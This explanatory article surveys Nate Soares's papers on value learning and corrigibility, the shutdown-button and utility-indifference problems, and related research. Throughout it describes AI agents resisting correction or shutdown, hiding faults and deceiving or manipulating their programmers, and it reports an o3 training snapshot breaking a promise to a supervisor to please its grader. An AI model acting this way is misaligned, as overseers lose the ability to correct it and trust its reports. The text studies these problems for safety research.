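# Nate Soares's technical papers on corrigibility, value learning and functional decision theory

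## What are the three papers, and what research programme did they belong to?

Nate Soares is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks from machines more intelligent than people. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and at first it mostly wrote and ran conferences about those risks. It became MIRI in 2013, when it turned to technical research, and Soares joined from Google the next year. Between 2014 and 2017 he wrote or co-wrote three papers on designing such machines. They cover how a machine could learn what people value, how its makers could keep the power to correct it, and how it should choose when others can predict its choice.

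The earliest is *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. A corrigible system, in their usage, tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it, change it or switch it off. MIRI put the paper online on 18 October 2014 with a short notice, *New paper* (2014). Soares presented it in January 2015 at a workshop on AI and ethics at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Austin, Texas.

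Soares wrote "The Value Learning Problem" alone. Value learning means building a system that learns its goal from data, instead of writing the goal by hand. MIRI issued the paper as a technical report on 29 January 2015 and described it in *New report* as the last of six reports on its research agenda. A workshop on ethics for AI at IJCAI, another large AI conference, accepted a revised version in 2016, so some later papers, including MIRI's own, cite it with that year.

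Yudkowsky and Soares posted "Functional Decision Theory" on the preprint server arXiv in October 2017. Under the theory, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that output matters, including in someone else's prediction of what the agent will do.

Soares was a research fellow at MIRI when the first two papers came out. On 1 June 2015 he took over as executive director from Luke Muehlhauser, who announced the handover in MIRI's *June 2015 Newsletter*. Soares was running the institute when the revised value learning paper and the decision theory paper appeared.

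### Utility functions, and why an agent would protect its own

Much of this work models an AI system as an agent with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Actions usually have uncertain outcomes, so the agent calculates each action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. An expected utility maximiser picks the action with the highest expected utility.

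Take a delivery robot whose utility function gives 10 to a parcel that arrives on time, 4 to one that arrives late and 0 to one that never arrives. On the main road 70% of parcels arrive on time and 30% arrive late, for an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. On a short cut 90% arrive on time and 10% disappear, for 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0. The robot takes the short cut. (Only the relative spacing of the numbers matters. Doubling all of them, or adding 5 to each, changes none of the robot's choices.)

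Now suppose the owner minds losing parcels far more than these numbers imply, and decides to lower the utility of a lost parcel from 0 to −20. Under the new function the short cut scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.0, so the robot would use the main road from then on. But the robot has to evaluate the change before it happens, when it has only the old function, which values a hundred more trips at 900 by the short cut and 820 by the main road. Accepting the correction would therefore lower its expected utility by 80. If the robot can find a way to avoid the correction while losing less than 80, it maximises expected utility by doing so.

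The general argument comes from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who held in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all sufficiently capable systems will protect their utility functions from modification, though he allowed for exceptional systems that would want to change theirs. The argument requires only that a future agent with the same goal will usually serve that goal better than one with a different goal, so the system needs no survival instinct or ill will towards its owner.

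Soares and colleagues consider an agent that maximises a function U and learns that its programmers had intended a different function, U*. Even though the agent knows this, switching to U* still rates badly according to U, so it has a reason to prevent the switch, and possibly a reason to let the programmers go on believing that it already has U*. They add that the problem arises only once an agent is capable enough to consider options such as disabling its shutdown code or manipulating the people who can shut it down. A simple program with a badly chosen goal has the same formal incentive but no means of acting on it.

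### MIRI's technical agenda

In December 2014, MIRI announced Soares and Fallenstein's research plan in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The plan was first titled "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests" and later renamed *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). Soares and Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and they divide the work of building one into three parts.

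The largest part, highly reliable agent designs, is about getting a system to pursue whatever goals it has, even in situations its programmers never imagined. It has four topics:

- realistic world-models, for an agent that is itself a piece of the world it is modelling;
- decision theory;
- logical uncertainty, or how to reason about mathematical facts one has not had time to work out;
- Vingean reflection, or how an agent can reason about agents smarter than itself.

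"Functional Decision Theory" belongs here, although it came almost three years after the agenda. "Toward Idealized Decision Theory", by Soares and Fallenstein, was the supporting paper on the topic in 2015. The agenda describes a difficulty in how a program picks the best action, which requires working out what would happen if it took each one. A deterministic program will take exactly one of them, so it needs some account of what "would happen" in the cases that cannot occur.

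"Corrigibility" is the supporting paper for the part of the programme on error-tolerant agent designs, which assumes that the programmers will get something wrong. Programmers can correct an ordinary program by stopping it and editing the code. A much more capable system could copy itself or acquire new hardware before anyone could do this, and by Omohundro's argument it would often have a reason to.

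"The Value Learning Problem" belongs to the third part, value specification. A reliable and correctable agent is still no use if it pursues the wrong goal, and Soares and Fallenstein think human intentions are too vague and context-dependent to write out in code. Greater intelligence alone will not make the agent pursue what people intended. They compare this with evolution, since people have worked out that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and still use contraceptives.

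The agenda omits many topics that matter for safety. Its authors say they chose problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, and that bore more on alignment than on AI in general. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because many researchers were already working on it. They also wanted problems that people could not safely leave for AI systems to solve later. Corrigibility is their clearest example, because it makes sense to ask a system to solve it only if that system has no incentive to deceive the people asking.

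### Idealised agents and toy problems

This work describes idealised agents that no one could have built in 2015. They have tidy utility functions and often unlimited time to think, and their situations may consist of two actions and a button. Soares and Fallenstein defend the approach with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because a machine's steps follow from one another by necessity and the moves in a game do not. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves and works backwards from the end. No computer could carry out the full search, but later programmers could use the description to understand what their short cuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of general intelligence before anyone built it, because they thought it unsafe to build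 first and understand afterwards in a field where mistakes could kill people.

The shutdown button has the same role in "Corrigibility". The authors say they do not expect to "literally attach shutdown buttons to real agents". They chose the button because switching a system off is the crudest form of correction, which makes the problem small enough to put into equations. Soares later described the method as trying to design an aligned system in theory, for example with a computer the size of Jupiter, and looking for the obstacles that remain.

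Yudkowsky set a modest standard for progress in an email appended to Soares (2016), *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. His example was utility indifference, Armstrong's idea of adding a compensating term to an agent's utility so that it expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. Yudkowsky wrote that the original proposal "completely failed to work". He still counted it as a large conceptual advance over joking that it might be dangerous to hold the off switch, because it turned the joke into an open problem.

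The chess analogy has a weakness. Shannon's ideal player was useful because practical chess programs approximated it, but in 2014 it was an open question whether practical AI systems would approximate anything in MIRI's agenda. Outside reviewers challenged this point most strongly.

### What outside reviewers made of it

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker run jointly by the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long assessment of MIRI. MIRI submitted five recent papers and results for review. The reviewers were four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, of Open Philanthropy's staff, spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research agenda.

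None of Soares's three papers was among the five. All five came from the "highly reliable agent designs" part of the agenda, four on logical uncertainty and one on systems that reason about themselves. The judgements of technical quality therefore apply to work related to the decision theory paper, and hardly at all to the papers on corrigibility and value learning, topics that academic groups took up more readily. The advisers judged relevance more broadly, considering the agenda as a whole.

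Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress", and compared the total output under review to what a bright graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. The advisers generally did not believe that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. Ten years later, developers build the most capable systems with deep learning, which so far counts against the agenda.

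The individual reviews are more mixed than the verdict. The best-received paper, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, showed how a proof-checking system could reason about its own proofs to a limited depth. An outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project. One of the internal advisers also found it impressive but was "really unexcited about this as safety research", because future systems would probably reason by rules of thumb and use formal proof only occasionally. The other papers fared worse. One reviewer found gaps in a central proof, for which MIRI then published clarifications. Another wanted less about how a reasoner behaves as its computation grows without limit and more about whether a given system behaves sensibly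 now.

Soares answered the reviews point by point. MIRI (2016) had already called them "generally negative" and their criticisms "reasonable". In his comments, Soares conceded that two of the papers were not compelling on their own. He said their value lay in a stronger result that grew out of them, logical induction, which is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. He did not accept the point about rules of thumb, arguing that a heuristic that approximates a failing method will probably fail too. He agreed that research closer to existing machine learning was worthwhile, but said others would do it without MIRI.

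He traced most of the dispute to two beliefs. Compared with the advisers, he thought it was much harder to align a very capable system without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and he thought basic research was more likely to change which kind of AI came first. Five technical papers could not settle either question. By MIRI's own account, the reviewers' lack of enthusiasm could not settle them either, because MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. That prediction may well have been right, but it left outsiders with very little evidence to judge by.

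Open Philanthropy gave $500,000, after considering and rejecting a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. Many of its reasons did not concern the papers themselves: few people were qualified to judge the work, MIRI had described the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, and a field this small benefited from an unusual point of view. In 2017 Open Philanthropy raised its support to $3.75 million over three years. By then, a highly regarded machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favourably. Its advisers' views still left Open Philanthropy sceptical on balance, but it now saw a stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

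### From research to public warning

MIRI had begun to widen its research before the reviews came out. Its second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, listed eight problems closer to existing technology, such as getting a system to detect when its training data don't determine the right answer. It kept value specification and error tolerance as its two themes and left highly reliable agent designs to the first agenda.

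The larger change came in the 2020s, after Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope in the research directions they had most believed in. In October 2023 MIRI announced that Malo Bourgon would become chief executive and Soares would become president. Soares wrote that morale had been low and that he had seen few hopeful paths, but that wider awareness of AI was "opening up new social and political possibilities". The next month Bourgon (2023) presented MIRI's view to a United States Senate forum on AI risk in *Written statement*. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public that calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI.

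## Can a machine learn what people value from examples?

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares 2015) begins with a machine told to find a cure for cancer that does not harm the patient. The task does not rule out stealing resources, kidnapping people for experiments or covering the countryside with robotic laboratories. The programmers would object to all of this, but they left their objections out of the goal. Soares thought it "difficult if not impossible" to write such a goal out in full, so the machine would have to learn it. He considered learning from labelled examples and from a model of the machine's operator, and found unsolved problems in both.

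### Why people cannot write the goal by hand

In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed training a simple program to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. An intelligent machine would then take whichever actions it predicted would produce the most recognised happiness. But the program responds to anything that looks happy, so the machine's best plan is to manufacture huge numbers of cheap, smiling animatronic figures. The material in one 70-kilogram person would make 10,000 figures of 7 grams each, and each figure counts as much as a person towards the machine's goal. Hibbard acknowledged the flaw in 2012.

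Soares argues that Hibbard's goal fails because of what it leaves out. He describes outcomes by the number of happy-looking objects, their average size and their average moral worth. In nearly all of human experience these have gone together, because the happy-looking objects were people. Hibbard's goal includes only the number, which is highest when the objects are tiny and have little moral worth. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that a system optimising some variables will often push those missing from its objective to extreme values.

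Adding rules to the goal doesn't stop the machine from maximising the count, so it will switch to the best plan the rules still allow. If the machine would build animatronics, its programmers can require that the emotions come from real people. It would then do best by drugging people. If they forbid drugs, the next best plan is to stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains directly. Even if the programmers cannot think of another harmful plan, the machine is still searching for ways to raise the count and may find one.

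Much simpler programs have found solutions that nobody imagined. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002 that they had used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that varies designs and keeps the best, to develop an oscillating circuit. The algorithm used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. A simulation with only the features people thought relevant would never have produced this solution.

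The argument depends on Yudkowsky's claim that no simple principle generates human values and that a mistake about one part of them can destroy nearly all the value of an outcome. Soares does not defend this claim in the paper. The argument also assumes a machine that searches hard for the highest possible score. Soares calls it promising to build systems that search less hard, but leaves that idea for other work.

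### Training on labelled outcomes

Nobody can write down rules for recognising a cat in a video, yet programmers can train a system to do it. Soares proposes the same indirect approach for values. The machine has a model of the world, which it uses to predict the outcomes of its possible actions, and a method for rating those outcomes. People supply examples of outcomes labelled good or bad, and the labels adjust the ratings. (A machine that already rates smiling animatronics highly would have a reason to remove this mechanism before new labels arrive, which makes value learning depend on corrigibility.)

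The labels have to refer to something in the machine's model of the world, and that model can change. Soares gives the example of programmers who want a machine to produce diamond. Their physics describes the world in terms of atoms, so they label each outcome by how many carbon atoms are bonded to four other carbon atoms. They also write a tool that finds the atoms in the machine's model. Later the machine discovers a better physics, which describes the world in terms of protons, neutrons and electrons, and the tool no longer finds any atoms.

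Suppose the machine gives the new physics a probability of 99.9%. Under the new physics, every outcome contains zero diamond, so a full vault scores the same as an empty one. Only the remaining 0.1% affects which plan scores higher, so the machine will put all its effort into the chance that indivisible carbon atoms still exist somewhere. It should have recognized that an atom whose nucleus has six protons is a carbon atom. Finding what a goal's terms refer to after such a change is called ontology identification, a problem Peter de Blanc introduced in 2011.

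Soares suggests that the machine could work out what the labels originally described, using the same methods it uses to infer facts about the world from its senses, and repeat this whenever its understanding of physics improves. He thinks the idea needs new insights before anyone can state it formally. Diamond is also an easy case, because chemistry defines it exactly, while no science defines a good life as precisely.

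The labeled examples can also leave out important cases. Soares retells a parable about a program trained to spot tanks hidden among trees. Someone photographed the empty woods on a sunny day and the tanks on a cloudy one. The program did very well, even on pictures held back from training, but failed on new ones because it had learned to measure brightness. The held-back pictures could not reveal the mistake because they came from the same two days.

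A set of examples about human welfare could fail in the same way. Its makers might label happy people as good and suffering people as bad, and never think to include a happy-looking animatronic labelled as worthless. A learner could then conclude that happy-looking things matter. A test set written by the same people would probably have the same gap. Soares wanted the machine to notice when its examples don't show whether some feature matters, and to ask. But outcomes have endless features, and the machine may not ask about the important ones first. He imagines one that spends a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and doesn't ask whether the happy people need brains until long after the programmers have lost interest.

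### Doing what the operator means

A machine with enough information about people could infer that they care more about brains than about wind. Soares therefore considers a design he calls "do what I mean". The programmers mark the part of the machine's world model that represents the operator, write rules for extracting that person's preferences from it, and have the machine rate outcomes by those preferences.

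The closest existing technique was inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000. It infers the reward an agent is pursuing from the agent's behaviour. Soares objects that existing versions describe preferences in terms of what a person observes. Suppose an operator asks the machine to take a friend into hiding. The machine could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well, and spend the savings on making the operator's life better. An operator who trusts the report might prefer what they observe in the second case, but hardly anyone who knew the facts would prefer that outcome.

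The design also gives the machine an incentive to change the operator's preferences. If its ratings depend on those preferences, it can get high ratings by replacing them with ones that are easy to satisfy. Its programmers cannot simply forbid it from influencing the operator, because every question it asks has some influence.

Some goals are unclear even to the person who has them. A machine could try to predict what its operator would want after learning more and hearing the best moral arguments. But a powerful search for persuasive arguments may find invalid ones that convince almost anyone. Asking the operator to judge these arguments would not help, because hearing one may be enough to impair their judgement.

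### Learning from human feedback

In June 2017, before these problems were solved, OpenAI described a method of learning from human preferences, the basis of what is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two outputs and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers train the main system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI used the method on GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023.

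This is value learning from labelled examples, but the raters label what they can see, while Soares wanted labels on outcomes in the world. A rater who reads that the friend is safe is in the same position as the deceived operator. Soares had also rejected controlling a machine through a reward signal, in a footnote, because he expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to behave as intended only until it could take control of the signal.

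### Do language models refute the paper?

GPT-4 usually did what its users meant and gave sensible answers to moral questions. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that this should make MIRI more hopeful. He said that GPT-4 was close to solving a problem MIRI had called hard, value specification, which means producing a function that people can consult and that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. He treated this as a step between understanding what people value and caring about it. He did not accuse MIRI of predicting that advanced machines would fail to understand people, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

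Barnett cited as evidence Soares's statement, in the 2016 revision of his paper, that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". He also cited Soares's talk at Google, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017), which uses the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called the scene a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

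In the comments under Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He wrote that the complexity of human values mattered because it made them harder to get into a machine's preferences. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Another commenter on MIRI's side pointed out that a program can also consult human values by dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers, but nobody thinks that solves alignment.

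Soares replied that the paper's abstract already said that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. He estimated that choosing a goal is less than 20% of the alignment problem. He thought GPT-4's answers did not settle even that part, because the difficulty is naming a goal that stays good when a very powerful system optimises for it, and no collection of answers to everyday dilemmas specifies such a goal.

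The paper supports Soares's point about understanding. The sentence he quoted is not in the 2015 abstract, which warns of a poor fit between human intentions and formal specification. But the 2015 introduction makes the same point at length, saying that a machine able to work out its makers' intentions must also "be purposefully constructed to pursue them".

Barnett is right about the middle of the paper. There Soares treats it as an open research problem to get a machine to see that brains matter more than wind, and to turn its knowledge of people into ratings that others can use. Anyone can now ask a chat model about the brains and get the right answer. Soares allowed that a machine with a good enough model of people "may already have the data needed", but he expected that getting the data out would take special machinery. Ordinary training on text turned out to be enough for much of this.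 Rob Bensinger of MIRI, whom Barnett quotes, conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such good language ability so early.

The timing also affects how developers can design these systems. A commenter who sided with Barnett argued that MIRI had expected machines to grasp human concepts only around the time they became superintelligent, too late for that understanding to help in designing them. If it comes years earlier, developers can use it while they still control the training. For example, another commenter suggested making systems reason in text that people can read.

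None of this refutes the paper's main claim. Its argument about Hibbard concerns the outcome that scores highest in a very wide search. Ordinary moral questions are a poor test of how a machine would rate such outcomes, just as the held-back photographs were a poor test of whether the network had learned to recognize tanks. GPT-4 is strong evidence that a machine can learn to rate familiar situations well, but it doesn't settle whether the ratings stay accurate in unfamiliar ones or whether they guide what the machine does. Researchers have since worked on both questions.

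### Inferring values that nobody has shown

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) addresses unfamiliar situations in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. He argues that people care about far more than their behaviour can reveal. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from other things the cousin surely values, such as health.

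He proposes that machines should infer some values from others in the same way. His formula gives the value of an outcome as its intrinsic value plus the difference the person believes it makes to the other outcomes they care about. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. To add some numbers, suppose she values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. Her expected value is −4 with the vaccine and −10 without it, so being vaccinated is worth 6 to her, even if she gets nothing else out of it.

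A system using inverse reinforcement learning might conclude from Miriam's behaviour that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It could not then infer that she wants to avoid flu, or that she would want a better treatment if one appeared. A machine that represented her reasons could make both inferences, and could extend them to catastrophes that have never happened.

De Font-Reaulx reports no experiment testing his proposal. He also argues that statistical learning cannot handle outcomes without precedent, which looks too strong now that models trained on text routinely answer questions like the one about the scorpion. He leaves open what a machine should do when a preference depends on a false belief, as with a smoker who thinks smoking is harmless. He also assumes that the machine's goal is to maximise the values it has inferred, so his method would help a machine understand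 people but would not make it act on that understanding.

### Serving people or serving the grader

The best recent evidence on what training makes a model pursue comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a 2026 study by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. They mention a real case similar to the tank parable, in which a pneumonia classifier learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. They investigated whether a language model learns to do what its grader rewards, the grader being the automated process that scores its work in training, instead of what people intend. A model that learned either one would behave identically as long as the grader rewards what people intend.

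To separate them, the researchers changed what the models believed. They used a language model to write thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer the opposite style. In the other, the preferences are swapped. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set and gave both copies the same programming tasks. A model that serves its users should write in the style it believes users prefer, and one that serves the grader should write in the style it believes the grader rewards. The two preferences had to conflict because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing.

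The fuller account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, includes a test of the method on models that the researchers had trained to please a known party. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the model trained to please users, which the researchers attributed to weak training.

They then applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little.

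A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found it could not finish its task without the tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
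|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In one transcript, selected by the researchers as an illustration, the late model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would run the tests and fail it for stopping, called its own plan "explicit deception", and broke the promise. The transcript shows, in a real model, the gap Soares described in 2015 between understanding an intention and pursuing it.

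The result comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the figures are not for the version of o3 that OpenAI released. The extra training on documents may have changed more than the models' beliefs. Højmark and colleagues do not know how closely the "grader" in their documents has to match the model's own concept of one, or whether longer training will reshape such concepts. This is a small version of the diamond problem. They expect reward-seeking to grow as companies scale up this kind of training. They also warn that tests can miss it, since a model that seeks a grader's approval will score well when the grader is checking for good behaviour.

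Some writers think a machine can be safe without having human values. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that a machine's motivations only have to produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually receives, which is much less demanding than learning everything people care about. The essay acknowledges that a machine with long-term goals might still find the nearest plan that its rules do not block, which was Soares's objection to patching Hibbard's goal. The o3 experiment shows another difficulty, because whether the late model kept its promise depended on what it believed about the grader and the leadership.

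## Can a machine with goals be built to accept being switched off?

A machine that has learned the wrong goal is less dangerous if its makers can still correct it. In "Corrigibility", Soares and colleagues asked whether a capable, goal-directed machine could have no incentive to resist correction. They found no design that worked, but they stated the problem precisely enough for others to try to solve it.

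By their definition, a corrigible agent does at least four things:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Any agent it builds must therefore be corrigible too.

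Soares and colleagues want an agent that has no incentive to deceive people or block the shutdown button, rather than one that is penalised for doing so. They expect penalties to fail as the extra rules on Hibbard's goal did, because the agent would search for a deception that the penalties don't cover. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

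### A button and two utility functions

They set five requirements for the utility function of an agent with a shutdown button:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to make someone else press it.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
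5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

In the model used in "Corrigibility", the agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button, and acts again. The programmers have two utility functions to work with. The normal function, U_N, is their first attempt at describing what they want and may be wrong, while the shutdown function, U_S, favours shutting down. The task is to combine the two into one function that meets all five requirements.

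The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and gives a fixed reward, c, for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose a robot expects 10 units of utility from finishing its work and thinks there is a 50% chance of a press. It can hide a fault from its programmers, which lowers the chance to 10% but reduces the utility of finishing its work to 9. It expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c if it doesn't interfere and 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c if it hides the fault, so it does better by hiding the fault whenever c is below 7.75. If it can instead provoke the programmers, raising the chance of a press to 90% with the same 1-unit reduction, it expects 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c, which is better than not interfering whenever c is above 10.25.

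Soares and colleagues prove that two such thresholds always exist when an agent can give something up to make a button press less or more likely. Too high a reward can be very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm to get its programmers to press it.

In the example, any reward between 7.75 and 10.25 is safe. But the range narrows as the agent loses less by interfering, and when it loses nothing, only a reward of exactly 10 is safe. Programmers can't rely on choosing that number in advance, because the value of continuing to run keeps changing. An agent that wins the lottery has more to lose from a shutdown, and one that suffers a setback may prefer to be shut down and collect the reward.

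### Utility indifference

Armstrong's answer was to let the agent calculate the reward itself. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent gets U_N if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it gets U_S plus a correction, f(a1), which depends on its first action, a1. The correction has to make the two cases equally good in expectation:

E[U_N | not pressed; a1] = E[U_S | pressed; a1] + f(a1)

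The left side is the utility the agent expects from its normal goal, given that it took action a1 and nobody pressed the button. Rearranging gives the correction:

f(a1) = E[U_N | not pressed; a1] − E[U_S | pressed; a1]

The first term compensates the agent for the work it would have done, and the second cancels whatever it expects to get from U_S, so the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing a press of the shutdown button.

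If p is the probability that the button is pressed, the expected utility of a1 is now (1 − p) × E[U_N | not pressed; a1] + p × E[U_N | not pressed; a1], which equals E[U_N | not pressed; a1] whatever the value of p. The robot scores 10 for leaving things alone and 9 for either hiding the fault or provoking its programmers, so it leaves things alone. After a press, its second action can no longer change the correction, so it maximises only U_S and shuts down.

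### The machinery and the coin

This scheme secures the agent's own shutdown but not the shutdown of anything it builds. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a construction project. Suppose that making the machines obey a stop signal would lower U_N by 0.01, and that U_S falls by 1,000 if they keep running after the button is pressed. The correction subtracts expected U_S, so it rises by 1,000 to offset the loss, and the agent leaves out the stop signal to avoid losing the 0.01. The agent will never give up even a little U_N to keep its machines or successors under control, however bad the result.

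The agent can also gain by arranging its own shutdown. Suppose U_N is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. If the button has not been pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so E[U_N | not pressed; a1] is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though doing so doesn't change the odds of the coin toss.

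With higher stakes, such an agent could take a wild gamble and have itself shut down unless it won. If it couldn't press the shutdown button itself, it could commit to doing damage after any bad luck, so that the programmers would press it. It would also have an incentive to change programmers who were inclined to shut it down after what it considered good news.

The authors compare this to evidential decision theory and suggest that reasoning about what an action causes might fix the problem. Jessica Taylor's later variant, causal indifference, uses this kind of reasoning. According to Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, it also gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building agents that ignore commands, but no reason to keep people properly informed.

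Soares and colleagues thought the machinery problem was harder, because requirements 4 and 5 conflict. Under requirement 5, an agent should act exactly like a U_N maximiser until someone presses the button. A U_N maximiser takes any gain, however small, even if its machines can't be stopped afterwards. Under requirement 4, the agent must give up some of those gains, but it isn't clear how many. An absolute requirement to preserve its ability to shut down would be a bad answer, since the agent might then spend vast resources checking and rechecking that ability.

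*Corrigibility* also assumes that someone could write U_S, the utility function meant to make the agent shut down safely. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every crane at once could endanger people nearby, while taking the building down safely could require parts of the agent to run for days. Holtman proved in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020) that a modified agent can satisfy all five of the paper's requirements, but he later described an agent that satisfies them and is still less corrigible than people would like.

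### An agent that is unsure of its goal

An agent that doesn't know exactly what people want might welcome their decision to switch it off, because the decision is evidence about what they want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this idea. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to a human. It can take the action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, letting the human switch it off.

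Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits for the human to decide, a rational human will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human is rational, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

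The robot's incentive to wait for the human disappears as it becomes certain, and human error then becomes a reason not to wait. If the human chooses wrongly 30% of the time, waiting is worth 3 in the example, which is still more than the 2 from going ahead. But a robot that is sure the action is worth 10 gets 10 by going ahead and only 7 by waiting. Not waiting is sometimes the right behaviour, and the paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

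"Corrigibility" had already objected to relying on uncertainty. Its example is an agent built to maximise people's internal satisfaction without knowing what satisfies them. The agent would be willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. But it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people, because it has no uncertainty about whether the programmers gave it the wrong goal.

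Carey (2017) stated this objection mathematically in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, named after cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game. In his example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. A safe action is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, and the robot doesn't know that this could happen. A robot with the error values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the human says about θ, and it ignores an instruction to shut down. In 5% of cases there is an error and θ is 1, which leads to a loss of 50. Averaged over all cases, that is a loss of 2.5, while the most the human can gain is 2.

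If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown instruction, the human can get an average of 0.9, but only if the robot cannot avoid the button. Carey concludes that the theorems about uncertain agents are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". This seems right, because a shutdown button is meant for failures that nobody allowed for, whereas the theorems hold when the truth is among the possibilities the robot considers.

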